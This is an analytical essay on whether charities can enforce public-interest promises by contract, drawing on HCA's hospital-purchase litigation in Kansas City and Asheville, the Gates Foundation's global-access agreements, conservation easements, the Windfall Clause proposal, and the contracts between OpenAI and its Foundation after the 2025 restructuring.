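Health Midwest, a nonprofit, owned nine hospitals around Kansas City and lacked the money to maintain and expand them. In November 2002 it agreed to sell them to HCA for $1.125 billion. HCA also promised capital expenditures, which are spending on lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. According to the contract terms quoted in the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC* (2017), HCA had to spend or commit to spend $300 million in the first two years and $50 million in each of the next three, and to account for it in an annual report. If it fell short in any of these periods, it had to pay the shortfall to Health Midwest immediately. A separate clause required HCA to make up the difference if it had not actually spent the full $450 million within a reasonable time after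 the fifth year.

The formal buyer was HM Acquisition, a company HCA had created for the purchase. HCA guaranteed all of HM Acquisition's promises, so HCA could not escape them by leaving that company without money.

Health Midwest planned to dissolve some years after the sale, so someone else would have to enforce the contract. The attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas had claimed authority over the sale proceeds. Health Midwest sued both four days after signing the contract and later settled. In the Missouri settlement, it agreed to create the Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, which would receive 80% of the net proceeds. A foundation in Kansas received the rest. In February 2004, both foundations signed an agreement with HM Acquisition and Health Midwest that made the foundations parties to the purchase contract.

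That agreement nearly left the Missouri foundation with nothing to enforce. Under one clause, the foundation took on Health Midwest's obligations, but Health Midwest assigned it no rights. HCA argued that the foundation therefore had no standing. But another clause entitled each party to specific performance of the purchase contract. The appeals court held that this clause let the foundation enforce any promise that affected money due to it, including the shortfall payments.

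### What counted as spending

The foundation sued in October 2009. By then HCA had built two new hospitals, in Independence and Lee's Summit, and closed the older ones it had bought there. The foundation argued that only spending on the hospitals HCA had bought should count toward the $450 million.

According to Insurance Journal (2013), Judge John Torrence held a three-week trial in 2011 and ruled for the foundation in January 2013. He awarded at least $162 million and appointed a special master, an outside specialist, to supervise a full accounting. During the accounting, the two sides agreed on the sums for another $77.5 million of shortfalls, though HCA still disputed the rules for calculating them. Torrence's final judgment in December 2015 came to $434 million, including interest and legal fees.

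In January 2017 the appeals court cut the award by more than half, as KCUR's *Appeals Court Cuts Award To Health Care Foundation From $434M To $188M* (2017) reported. Under the contract, HCA's accounting policies would determine the amount of spending. The cost of a new hospital is a capital expenditure under standard accounting rules, so the court counted the new buildings.

But HCA also wanted credit for money it had only planned to spend. It had mentioned large sums for new hospitals at an unspecified future time in its annual reports, and it argued that these were "commitments to spend". The court rejected this because accounting rules don't treat an intention as a commitment. HCA caught up in the later periods, but it was still $165.7 million short for the first two years.

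| Millions of dollars | Trial court, December 2015 | Appeals court, January 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfall in spending | 239.44 | 165.74 |
| Interest on the shortfall before judgment | 167.11 | 0 |
| Legal fees and costs | 27.18 (including interest) | 22.33 |
| Total | 433.73 | 188.07 |

The appeals court entered this judgment itself instead of sending the case back for another calculation. It also ordered simple interest of 9% a year from December 2015, which adds about $17 million a year. HCA therefore owed roughly $207 million on the day of the ruling.

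### Why HCA had to pay for being late

HCA had spent more than $450 million by the end of the five years, but too little in the first two. Torrence had also found that HCA made every necessary improvement to the old hospitals. So HCA argued that Torrence's $239 million award for the shortfalls was an unenforceable penalty.

The court replied that the shortfall clause covered an unpaid part of HCA's purchase price and was not a liquidated damages clause, because Health Midwest had sold its hospitals partly in return for investment on a fixed schedule. The court also treated the case as a request for specific performance, so the foundation did not have to prove a loss.

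This ruling is very helpful to charities, since the loss from a broken public-interest promise is usually hard to prove. But it was generous, because when a company spends money two years late, the natural measure of the harm is the value of having the money two years earlier, which is far less than the whole sum. The court also called the shortfall the "appropriate measure of damages", which is hard to reconcile with its view that the clause was about price. A court in Delaware or New York might call the same clause a penalty. Still, a charity would be wise to copy the structure and have the company promise, as part of the original bargain, either to do something by a certain date or to pay a stated amount.

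The money went to the foundation, not the hospitals. This gave the foundation a strong reason to sue, but it also meant the foundation would gain more if HCA breached the contract than if it spent the money on time. A foundation in that position might be slow to warn the company that it was about to miss a deadline.

### Asheville: a promise not to discontinue services

In 2019 HCA paid $1.5 billion for Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in western North Carolina. HCA promised that for ten years, with an exception for events beyond its control, it would "not discontinue the provision of" a list of services at Mission Hospital in Asheville, including emergency and cancer care. The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) describes the contract and the dispute over it.

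Mission Health also began to wind down after the sale, and the arrangements for enforcing its contract were more elaborate than in Kansas City:

- Dogwood Health Trust, a foundation funded with money from the sale, as Jones reported in *Attorney General Sues HCA and Mission Alleging Violations of Purchase Agreement* (2023), can enforce the promises about services.
- If the state attorney general concludes that Dogwood has failed to enforce them, he can notify Dogwood, wait 40 days, and then sue on its behalf.
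- An independent monitor oversees HCA's compliance. According to Jones, the attorney general at the time, Josh Stein, made this a condition of not objecting to the sale.
- An advisory board can agree in writing to let HCA end a service, so it has the power of release.

According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*, Stein also got HCA's commitments on the system's facilities and services extended from 2024 to 2029. But his review did not change the clause on Mission Hospital's services, which is the subject of the lawsuit.

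Mission Health's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted the list to be a general description of what the hospital did. HCA insisted on a literal list because it did not want vague obligations that people could argue about later. Paulus conceded in August 2018, writing to HCA that he was trusting it to continue obvious services that the list left out. He added, "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal."

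Before Stein approved the sale, one of his lawyers, Jennifer Harrod, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at their current levels, but that the contract did not require this and HCA said it would never have agreed to it. Adding a sentence about service levels to the contract at that point might have prevented the dispute, or it might have ended the deal.

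### The lawsuit over Mission Hospital

By the end of 2023 the state had received more than 500 complaints about HCA's management, according to Healthcare Dive. Stein notified Dogwood on October 31 that it had failed to enforce the contract, and he sued HCA on December 14 (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Steins Oversight of HCA Healthcare*, 2023). He asked the court to order HCA to restore emergency and cancer care to the level Mission Hospital had provided before the sale. His successor, Jeff Jackson, took over the case in January 2025 and decided to continue it. HCA's lawyers had reportedly hoped he would drop it (Jones, *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*).

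In *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*, Jones quotes HCA's reply that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required". HCA argued that it would break its promise only if it eliminated a service completely. The attorney general interpreted the same promise as requiring at least the level of service that existed in 2019.

Judge Julianna Earp ruled on July 27, 2026 that both readings were reasonable, so the meaning of "shall not discontinue" has to go to trial. But she rejected HCA's argument that "provision" of a service meant supplying the rooms, equipment and staff, and that independent doctors decided whether patients got treated. Earp held that HCA had to make the services themselves available.

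The evidence on cancer care shows how much the wording of a promise matters. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 a year later, after most of them had left. If HCA had promised to treat at least 100 new patients a month, it would clearly have broken that promise. But it promised not to "discontinue" cancer services, so Earp could not decide without a trial whether it had kept its word.

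The promise about emergency care was somewhat better. It required services "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program", which refers to standards published by the American College of Surgeons. These include numerical limits, such as no more than two intensive-care patients per nurse. Two nurses gave evidence that the hospital often had three patients per nurse. Mission Hospital's chief nursing officer at the time said this happened less than four times a month. Earp thought a court could find that even this was too often, but the word "generally" meant she could not decide the question herself. She dismissed a smaller claim, about ear, nose and throat surgery, because the attorney general had produced no evidence for it.

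HCA also tried to use Harrod's email against the state, arguing that the attorney general had known the contract did not guarantee service levels and so should not be allowed to claim now that it did. Lawyers call this estoppel, and courts rarely apply it to governments. Earp left the question for trial, but she held that the government's usual protection from estoppel did not apply because the attorney general was using a right under a contract, not his official powers. A regulator that enforces a promise by contract may therefore be held to what its staff wrote during the negotiations.

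Most of the claims can now go to trial, but McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported that no date had been set. Earp is retiring, according to Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026) reported that HCA began in October to dispute that the state had any authority to enforce the contract. According to Jones, HCA had agreed in 2019 that the attorney general could enforce it.

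The ten-year promise expires in January 2029. The weaker promise that replaces it lets HCA stop a service if it cannot find the doctors or other clinical staff. The longer the litigation lasts, the less patients will gain if the state wins.

Dogwood did not bring the case, even though it had the right to sue and plenty of money, and had joined Stein in notifying HCA of two potential breaches. One possible reason is that it had little to gain. The Kansas City foundation was suing for money that it would receive, whereas the order Stein wanted would help patients and leave Dogwood with the legal bills. Two cases are not enough to establish this, but they suggest that relying on a single charity to sue is risky, however rich it is. The attorney general's backup right is the best feature of the Mission contract.

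### The Gates Foundation's right to leave

The Gates Foundation buys shares in drug and vaccine companies to get them to work on diseases of the poor. American tax law allows a charitable foundation to make such investments if their main purpose is charity rather than profit. The foundation therefore has the companies promise "global access", which broadly means making the resulting products available and affordable in poor countries.

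The company makes these promises in a letter agreement that it signs alongside the share purchase. In its letter agreement with the foundation, the German vaccine company BioNTech makes the access commitments "as a condition to the Foundation making the Foundation Investment", according to the contract database Law Insider. This wording shows that the company receives the investment in exchange for its promise. The foundation is also a stockholder, so section 122(18) would cover the contract if the company were incorporated in Delaware.

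The agreements also define a "Charitability Default". In the versions in Law Insider's *Common use of Withdrawal Right Clause in Contracts*, a default occurs if the company misuses the foundation's money or "is in material breach of the Global Access Commitments". The foundation can then use its withdrawal right, which requires the company to buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer.

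A second remedy gives the foundation access to the technology. Paul Brest, a former dean of Stanford Law School, reviewed the foundation's investments in 2016 and found that the side letters let it obtain the intellectual property it needs to continue a project with another partner, according to ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19*. If a company loses interest in a tuberculosis vaccine, for example, the foundation can take the vaccine elsewhere.

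Neither remedy requires a judge to supervise a laboratory for years. The judge only has to order a payment or a license.

The buy-back right is worth least when the company is in trouble. A company that has run out of money can't buy back its shares, and corporate law generally forbids buy-backs that would leave creditors unpaid. A very successful company can easily afford to buy out the foundation, and might be glad to if the access promises ended with the investment. A careful contract would therefore make those promises continue after a buy-out.

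ImpactAlpha judged that the access agreements failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The foundation had invested in BioNTech in 2019 to support work on HIV and tuberculosis, and the COVID-19 vaccine that the company developed with Pfizer went mainly to rich countries at first. The foundation had probably bargained for access only to the products it was paying for, and not to a COVID-19 vaccine, so BioNTech didn't necessarily break its promises. A charity that contracts with an AI company could easily make the same mistake by covering only the models or dangers it knows about when it signs.

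The right to take over the technology also suits some AI missions much better than others. If Alder AI promised to offer its medical model cheaply to poor countries and then refused, a charity with a license could offer the model instead. But if Alder released a dangerous model, having a copy would not help the charity.

### Land: a promise that binds later owners

A contract normally binds only the people who make it. Suppose a rancher promises a land trust, a charity that protects land, that she will never build on her ranch, and then sells the ranch to a developer. The land trust may be able to sue the rancher, but the developer promised nothing and can usually build.

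To prevent this, land trusts use conservation easements. The rancher gives or sells the land trust a property right to stop anyone from building on the ranch. She can still graze cattle there, sell the ranch or leave it to her children. The land trust records the easement in the public land records, and it then binds every later owner, even though they never signed it. If one of them tries to build, the land trust can ask a court for an injunction.

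Under traditional common law, courts were reluctant to enforce rights like this when the holder owned no land nearby, so state legislatures passed statutes to allow them. Easements are also harder to release than ordinary contracts. Owners who want a federal tax deduction for donating one must make it permanent, and generally only a court can end it, and only if changed conditions have made its purpose impossible or impractical. The land trust's directors therefore can't sell the developer a release on their own.

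AI models have no equivalent to these restrictions on land. A ranch can't be moved, and a buyer can look up the restrictions on it before paying. But a company can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to another country in hours, and no public register records who has them or on what conditions. Patents come a little closer, because someone who buys a patent generally has to respect licenses that the previous owner granted. However, this only protects a charity's right to use a technology and doesn't let the charity stop the new owner from using it.

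A charity could make Alder promise not to sell its models unless the buyer accepts the same restrictions. If Alder broke this promise, the charity could sue Alder, which by then might have no models and no money. The charity would have a claim against the buyer only in special circumstances, for example if the buyer had knowingly helped Alder break the contract. The charity would therefore need to find out about the sale beforehand and ask a court to block it.

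### What AI missions lack

HCA lost in Kansas City because accountants could measure whether it had kept its promise, the foundation could afford the case, and the contract already stated what HCA owed if it fell short. A mission to "benefit humanity" has no such measure. The accounting rules that decided the Kansas City case existed long before the contract, and so did the surgeons' standards that Earp used for emergency care at Mission. AI companies publish many test results, but there is no comparable standard a judge could use to decide whether a company has developed AI safely.

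An AI company could still make a promise like the one in Kansas City. Alder could agree to spend at least $100 million a year on safety research and to pay any shortfall to a charity. A court could easily enforce this if the contract defined safety research tightly enough to stop Alder from relabeling ordinary engineering. But spending is a poor measure of whether the mission is succeeding. HCA had to pay even though it had made all the necessary improvements, and Alder could spend the full $100 million and still release a dangerous model.

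Money for lawyers is easier to arrange. The Kansas City foundation ran up more than $22 million in legal fees and costs, and the case took over seven years from filing to the appeal ruling. It could afford this because its money came from the hospital sale and did not depend on HCA's goodwill. An AI company could give a charity a large sum at the start, with no right to take it back. Otherwise, the charity would be in the position of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, whose funding stopped when the dispute became serious.

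The remedy is the hardest part to reproduce for an AI company. A payment that arrives seven years late can include interest, and HCA could still restore some cancer services by hiring more oncologists. But a company cannot take back a model once other people have copies of it. To enforce a promise about releases, the charity would need to know about a release in advance and get a court order within days.

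## The Windfall Clause: an AI company's promise to a charity

AI's closest equivalent to HCA's promise in Kansas City is the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal that AI companies agree by contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. A detailed legal study of the Clause concluded that a company with good lawyers could probably escape it, even though the promise should be fairly easy to enforce because profits are much easier to measure than progress toward a mission. A promise to "benefit humanity" would be harder to enforce in almost every respect.

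### How the Clause would work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research center, developed it into an outline for a contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). The company would sign it with a "distributor", such as a charity, which would spend the money for the benefit of humanity and could sue if the company didn't pay.

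They define a windfall as annual profits, before income tax, of at least about 1% of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
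| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

When the report appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even the second bracket. The small payments in that bracket have a legal purpose, because a company that has paid 1% for some years will find it hard to argue that it never meant the Clause to be binding.

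### What the promise costs when a company signs

Delaware courts expect corporate donations to be reasonable, and they use the limit on tax deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company well into the third bracket would exceed this. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the board made it. They assume that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounting at 10% a year, they get an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.)

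*The Windfall Clause* compares the company's promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million that year, but the options were reasonable when the board granted them.

The argument weakens as AI improves. If a company today had a 10% chance of owing the same payments from 2036, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has the most to lose by signing.

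### Who has signed

No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, including OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for its charity. It dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring.

There seems to have been little new legal work on the Clause since 2025, and the companies have been designing their own schemes instead. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Those shares would be worth roughly $75 billion at the November 20 price. One advantage over the Clause is that the fund would not have to wait for a windfall. But the fund is an entity within Anthropic,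 so it is hard to imagine it suing Anthropic. The founders' separate giving pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to Canelakes (2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), who puts it at $112 billion.

### The Clause in English law

In 2022 a law student studied the Clause under English law in *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which calls the charity "the Counterparty". It belonged to a planned series on seven common-law jurisdictions, but the student shelved the project in 2023 because of other research. These were the student's conclusions:

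| Legal question | Is it a problem? | Is it easy to fix? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are there valuable remedies for a breach? | Yes | No |
| Will a court imply a duty of good faith? | Maybe | No |
| Does the Clause break competition law? | Maybe | Yes |
| Can the company easily issue new shares to the charity? | Maybe | Maybe |
| Do directors breach their duties by signing? | No | – |
| Can the charity give good consideration? | No | – |
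| Can a charity that gives nothing in return enforce the Clause? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the law limit the size or nature of donations? | Maybe | Yes |
| Can the company avoid the Clause by paying dividends first? | No | – |

Consideration is easy to supply because English courts don't ask whether a bargain is fair. In one case, three used chocolate wrappers were enough. The charity could make a small payment or help the company with its other donations. The company could also sign a deed, which needs no consideration, but English courts will not order specific performance of a deed for someone who gave nothing. The student therefore recommends using a deed and also having the charity provide consideration. In the United States, under an influential summary of contract law, a pledge to a charity would be binding even without proof that the charity relied on it. California and New York require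 some reliance, though O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a body to distribute the money would count.

English directors must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success, and a court will overrule them only for bad faith or a decision that no reasonable director could make. A board could easily justify the Clause by arguing that it would build goodwill and help with recruitment. But the student rejects the comparison between the Clause and stock options because options, unlike a windfall payment, give executives a reason to make the company more valuable.

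The Clause could also breach UK competition law, which forbids "concerted practices" that distort trade. Companies can engage in one just by announcing their plans in public. If several AI companies signed the Clause and urged their competitors to follow, the regulator could in theory treat this as an arrangement to compete less hard on research. It could fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the Clause would be void. A company that owed a windfall payment every year might even welcome such a ruling, because it would end the obligation. The student thought all this unlikely and advised companies to avoid loud publicity. However, O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to sign partly for the goodwill, which is hard to earn without publicity.

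Good faith matters because nobody can list every way around the Clause in advance. American law implies a duty of good faith into contracts, although Delaware courts use it sparingly. English courts rarely imply one and often read even a written good faith clause narrowly. In 2013 the Court of Appeal confined such a clause in a hospital services contract to two specific matters. The student suggests explaining the Clause's purpose at the start of the contract and including both general and specific duties of good faith. Another suggestion, to add flat prohibitions that don't depend on anyone's motives, seems more useful. For example, the company could promise to give the charity a day's notice before granting anyone else rights in its technology in exchange for shares.

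### Moving the windfall out of reach

The company might try to avoid the Clause by selling its best technology to another company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that this would work, because the sale price would count as profit under the Clause. The seller would have to charge full value for the technology, and the charity would get its share of the price.

But the owners can arrange a sale in which the company never receives that value. The student's companion post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, gives an example, applied here to Alder AI, the hypothetical company from earlier sections. A large stockholder privately believes that one of Alder's business units will soon produce a windfall. The stockholder gets Alder to sell the unit to a second company for shares in that company, and Alder distributes the shares to its own stockholders as a dividend. Since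 few people expect a windfall, the shares are not yet worth enough to trigger the Clause. When the windfall arrives, Alder's stockholders own part of it through the second company, which owes the charity nothing.

Alder could also transfer its technology to another company with the same owners and then pay that company so much for a license that Alder made no profit. Both schemes would probably breach a duty of good faith, if there was one, but the charity would have to prove what Alder and the buyer knew.

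English law can reverse a transaction meant to cheat creditors, but only if the seller received significantly less than it gave. That is very hard to show for technology whose value most people still doubt. The student also considered giving the charity part ownership of the technology through a trust, which would work a little like a conservation easement. The charity would still have to prove which system generated the windfall.

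### Why the charity's loss is hard to measure

If Alder has earned $5 trillion and refuses to pay, the charity can sue for the $488 billion. The charity's claim is weaker if Alder breaks the contract before the windfall, for example by secretly selling its most promising model. English courts then estimate the value of the chance that the claimant lost, but they ignore a chance that is only "remote speculation". A judge who thought Alder had a 5% chance of owing one payment of $488 billion might award about $24 billion, but a more skeptical judge might award nothing.

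American law has a similar problem. The casebook chapter *Breach* quotes the rule that a claimant's loss depends on what the contract would actually have been worth, not on "the injured party's hopes when he made the contract". Claimants must also prove their loss with reasonable certainty.

The student was writing before ChatGPT came out, when a lawyer would have sounded foolish telling a court that an AI company would soon earn 1% of gross world product. That claim would sound more plausible now that the stock market values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. But the charity would still need evidence of Alder's prospects, and Alder would hold most of it.

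*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* suggests two ways to avoid a skeptical judge. The contract could send disputes about the size of the loss to a panel of experts, though Alder would insist on including experts who doubt that AI will advance quickly. Or both sides could state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, which might stop Alder from arguing otherwise in court. The student thought a court would more likely than not strike out this statement as a disguised penalty.

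Damages that only compensate the charity are a weak deterrent, even if the court calculates them exactly. Suppose Alder owes $488 billion, and fighting the charity in court would cost it $1 billion. If the court can only order it to pay the same $488 billion, refusing to pay is cheaper on average unless the charity has a better than 99.8% chance of winning. Economists call this efficient breach. The calculation leaves out interest and the harm to Alder's reputation, which might be large.

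The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a similar point in 2020. According to *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the Clause for a single year. That figure seems to assume the Clause would take nearly everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative schedule, with gross world product at $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, but it would still have far more to spend on lawyers than any charity.

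### When a court will order the company to perform

Specific performance would avoid the need to measure the loss. But English courts will refuse it in several situations that are likely to arise under the Clause:

- Damages would be adequate, as they usually are when the promise is to pay money.
- The charity gave nothing in return for the promise.
- The order would force the company to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith, such as an innocent buyer of its technology.

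English judges insist on deciding for themselves whether to order specific performance, even if a clause in the contract says the charity is entitled to it. A leading textbook warns that such a clause would reduce the court to "a rubber stamp". The student would include one anyway, partly as a bluff. A better solution is for the company to promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

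English courts almost always grant an injunction to stop someone from doing something they have promised not to do. But a company can transfer rights in an AI system instantly, so the charity would need advance notice.

The charity would be in a stronger position in Delaware than in England. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) finds that Delaware courts defer to clauses in merger agreements that provide for specific performance. The courts also accept that harm is irreparable if any award of damages would be speculative. The uncertainty that would defeat the charity's claim for damages could therefore help it get an order for specific performance. Courts might defer less to a charity's contract than to a merger agreement between two large companies, but the charity would still have an advantage in Delaware.

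The student advises English companies to look for a better governing law, and companies elsewhere to avoid English law. This advice is sensible for remedies, but it would not help a charity contracting with a Delaware company overcome section 141(a), which protects the board's power to manage the company whatever law governs the contract.

### When a fixed sum is a penalty

Because the loss is so hard to measure, the contract could state in advance how much the company owes if it breaks its promise. English courts strike out such a clause if the sum is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. The UK Supreme Court set this test in a 2015 ruling that also covered the case of a driver charged £85 for staying too long in a free parking lot. The company managing the lot lost nothing when he overstayed, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave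 on time, so the court upheld the charge.

That reasoning could help a charity, whose interest in performance also goes beyond its own finances. The student was more pessimistic, because a court might see a payment of billions of pounds as extravagant when the charity had paid almost nothing for the promise and might never have received anything under it. Earlier cases also mostly concerned commercial interests. But a moderate sum tied to a specific breach, such as failing to give notice, would have a reasonable chance of being enforced.

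Delaware's general rule is less generous because it requires the sum to be a reasonable forecast of the loss. In *Crispo v. Musk*, which arose from the purchase of Twitter, the Court of Chancery considered clauses that let a company claim the premium its stockholders lose when a buyer backs out. *Lost Premium Damages* explains that the court held these clauses unenforceable because the premium would have gone to the stockholders, so the company itself had not lost it. The legislature responded by relaxing the rule for mergers. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the new provision allows even penalty clauses in merger agreements.

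The new provision probably doesn't cover an ordinary contract with a charity, because that isn't a merger agreement. The reasoning in *Crispo* could then be a serious problem for a charity that claims compensation for harm to the public. HCA's shortfall payments avoided this problem because they were part of the purchase price.

### Replacing the money with "benefit humanity"

Suppose that Alder promises the charity to "benefit humanity" instead of promising a share of its windfall. Most of the charity's difficulties grow:

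1. The charity must show that there is a contract. The Windfall Clause has a formula with numbers in it, while a court might find "benefit humanity" too vague to enforce at all.
2. It must prove a breach. For the Clause, a judge can compare Alder's accounts with a published estimate of gross world product. To decide whether Alder has benefited humanity, the judge would probably ask only whether Alder had honestly tried. That is close to the test that directors of a public benefit corporation already face, so the charity would have gained little from the contract except standing to sue.
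3. It must prove a loss. An overdue windfall payment is the charity's own money, but if Alder harms humanity, nearly all of the loss falls on other people.
4. A fixed sum is harder to defend. The same payment would be due whether Alder published a slightly misleading advertisement or released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. No single figure is a reasonable estimate of both.
5. An order is harder to write. A judge can order Alder to pay $488 billion and then close the case, but an order to benefit humanity would never end.

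AI companies have used vague terms in contracts before. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft once limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology after OpenAI reached AGI, which was very hard to define. The companies have since dropped that clause, and Willison (2026) traces its history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Both companies could afford the best lawyers, so a charity is unlikely to define "benefit humanity" more clearly than they defined AGI.

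The risk from competition law also grows once several companies sign. The Windfall Clause leaves companies free to sell whatever they like, but if they all promised the same charity to delay dangerous models, a regulator could see this as an agreement to hold back products. A company that made this promise alone would face much less risk.

The charity could easily show that money is an inadequate remedy for a dangerous release. That would help it get an injunction, but only if the promise were narrower than this one.

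A promise of money is therefore much easier to enforce, but it does little to protect the mission. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the Clause distributes the profits from advanced AI, not control over it. Alder could release a dangerous model, earn $5 trillion from it, and pay the charity its $488 billion on time without breaking the contract.

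## OpenAI and its foundation: a company under contract to the charity that controls it

OpenAI has already made contracts about its mission with the charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. Until October 2025, the agreement that governed OpenAI's for-profit arm put the mission above profit. That agreement ended when OpenAI restructured, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the company make two narrower contracts with the Foundation. The Foundation can enforce them in its own name, as an independent charity could, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would have to decide whether to sue a company they help direct.

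### The agreement that put the mission above profit

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC run it under a contract called an operating agreement, and Delaware law allows this contract to change or remove the managers' fiduciary duties. A corporation has much less freedom to do this.

OpenAI used that freedom to put its mission first. Under the operating agreement, the company existed to advance the charity's mission. Its duty to that mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the agreement. OpenAI has not published the full text.

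The charity hardly needed a court to enforce the agreement, because it managed the company through a wholly owned subsidiary. The agreement mainly protected the charity from investors. If the charity delayed a profitable model for safety, investors could not easily complain, because OpenAI had warned them that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. The agreement also helped the attorneys general, since the charity's board had full control of the company.

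OpenAI's earlier structure could not protect the board from pressure outside the courts, as the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 showed. It also lasted only as long as the charity and the investors both wanted it. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that the money OpenAI had raised was conditional on changing it. The same letter quotes former employees who had called that structure a "fundamental safeguard".

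The charity agreed to the change. It received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to more shares if the price rises enough). It had previously owned a reported 2% and the right to all profits above the investors' caps. Whether this was a good exchange depends on the value of the warrant and the old caps, neither of which OpenAI has fully disclosed. Still, the charity released a company from a strong promise about its mission and received a large block of shares. This is much like the risk that Alder AI's buyer would offer its charity a donation.

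On October 28, 2025, the LLC became a public benefit corporation, whose directors by default only have to balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain had pointed out in May that the charity's power to choose directors would not change this, because any director it appoints, including a replacement for one it dismisses, has the same duty to balance. The attorneys general therefore had OpenAI add a clause to the company's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. On other subjects, such as lobbying, directors still balance the mission against other interests.

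### The approval right and the support agreement

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the Foundation describes the two new contracts. Paragraph 9 calls for a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 13 calls for a Support and Services Agreement, which requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission.

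The memorandum protects the two contracts differently:

| | Approval-right contract | Support and Services Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company owes | The committee's approval for actions on safety and security | Staff, technology and other support |
| Who decides if the two sides disagree | Not specified | The Foundation's board |
| How the contract can end | Not specified | Only with the Foundation's written consent |
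| What the attorney general receives | The contract and any material amendments | Not specified |
| Published | No | No |

The company cannot rewrite either contract by itself, but courts often let either side end a contract with no fixed term by giving reasonable notice. The Support and Services Agreement rules this out. The approval-right contract may do so too, but outsiders cannot check. Oddly, the memorandum protects the supply of staff more explicitly than the power to stop a dangerous model.

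The attorney general's right to a copy of amendments is a weaker safeguard than a right to consent to them. The company and the Foundation have to provide amendments "promptly", which could mean after they take effect. Paragraph 11 also requires the Foundation to give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. If the company simply cancelled the approval right, it would invite a dispute with the attorney general, because the memorandum called for that contract.

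At least the approval right should be valid under Delaware law. The Foundation is a stockholder, so section 122(18), passed after the Moelis ruling, should cover the contract.

### What the committee can approve

An approval right could require the company to wait for the committee's consent before each release, or it could let the company go ahead unless the committee objects. If silence counts as consent, a committee of part-time directors could easily miss a problem and so allow the release.

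The memorandum ties the right to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which sounds closer to a power to object. OpenAI (2025) wrote in February of that year that the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until the company had addressed any safety concerns. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, company leaders approve or reject the safeguards an internal group recommends, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told reporters that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025).

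But those powers can be strong. Under paragraph 11, the committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This power is better than a promise to follow a safety policy, because the company cannot get around it by loosening the policy.

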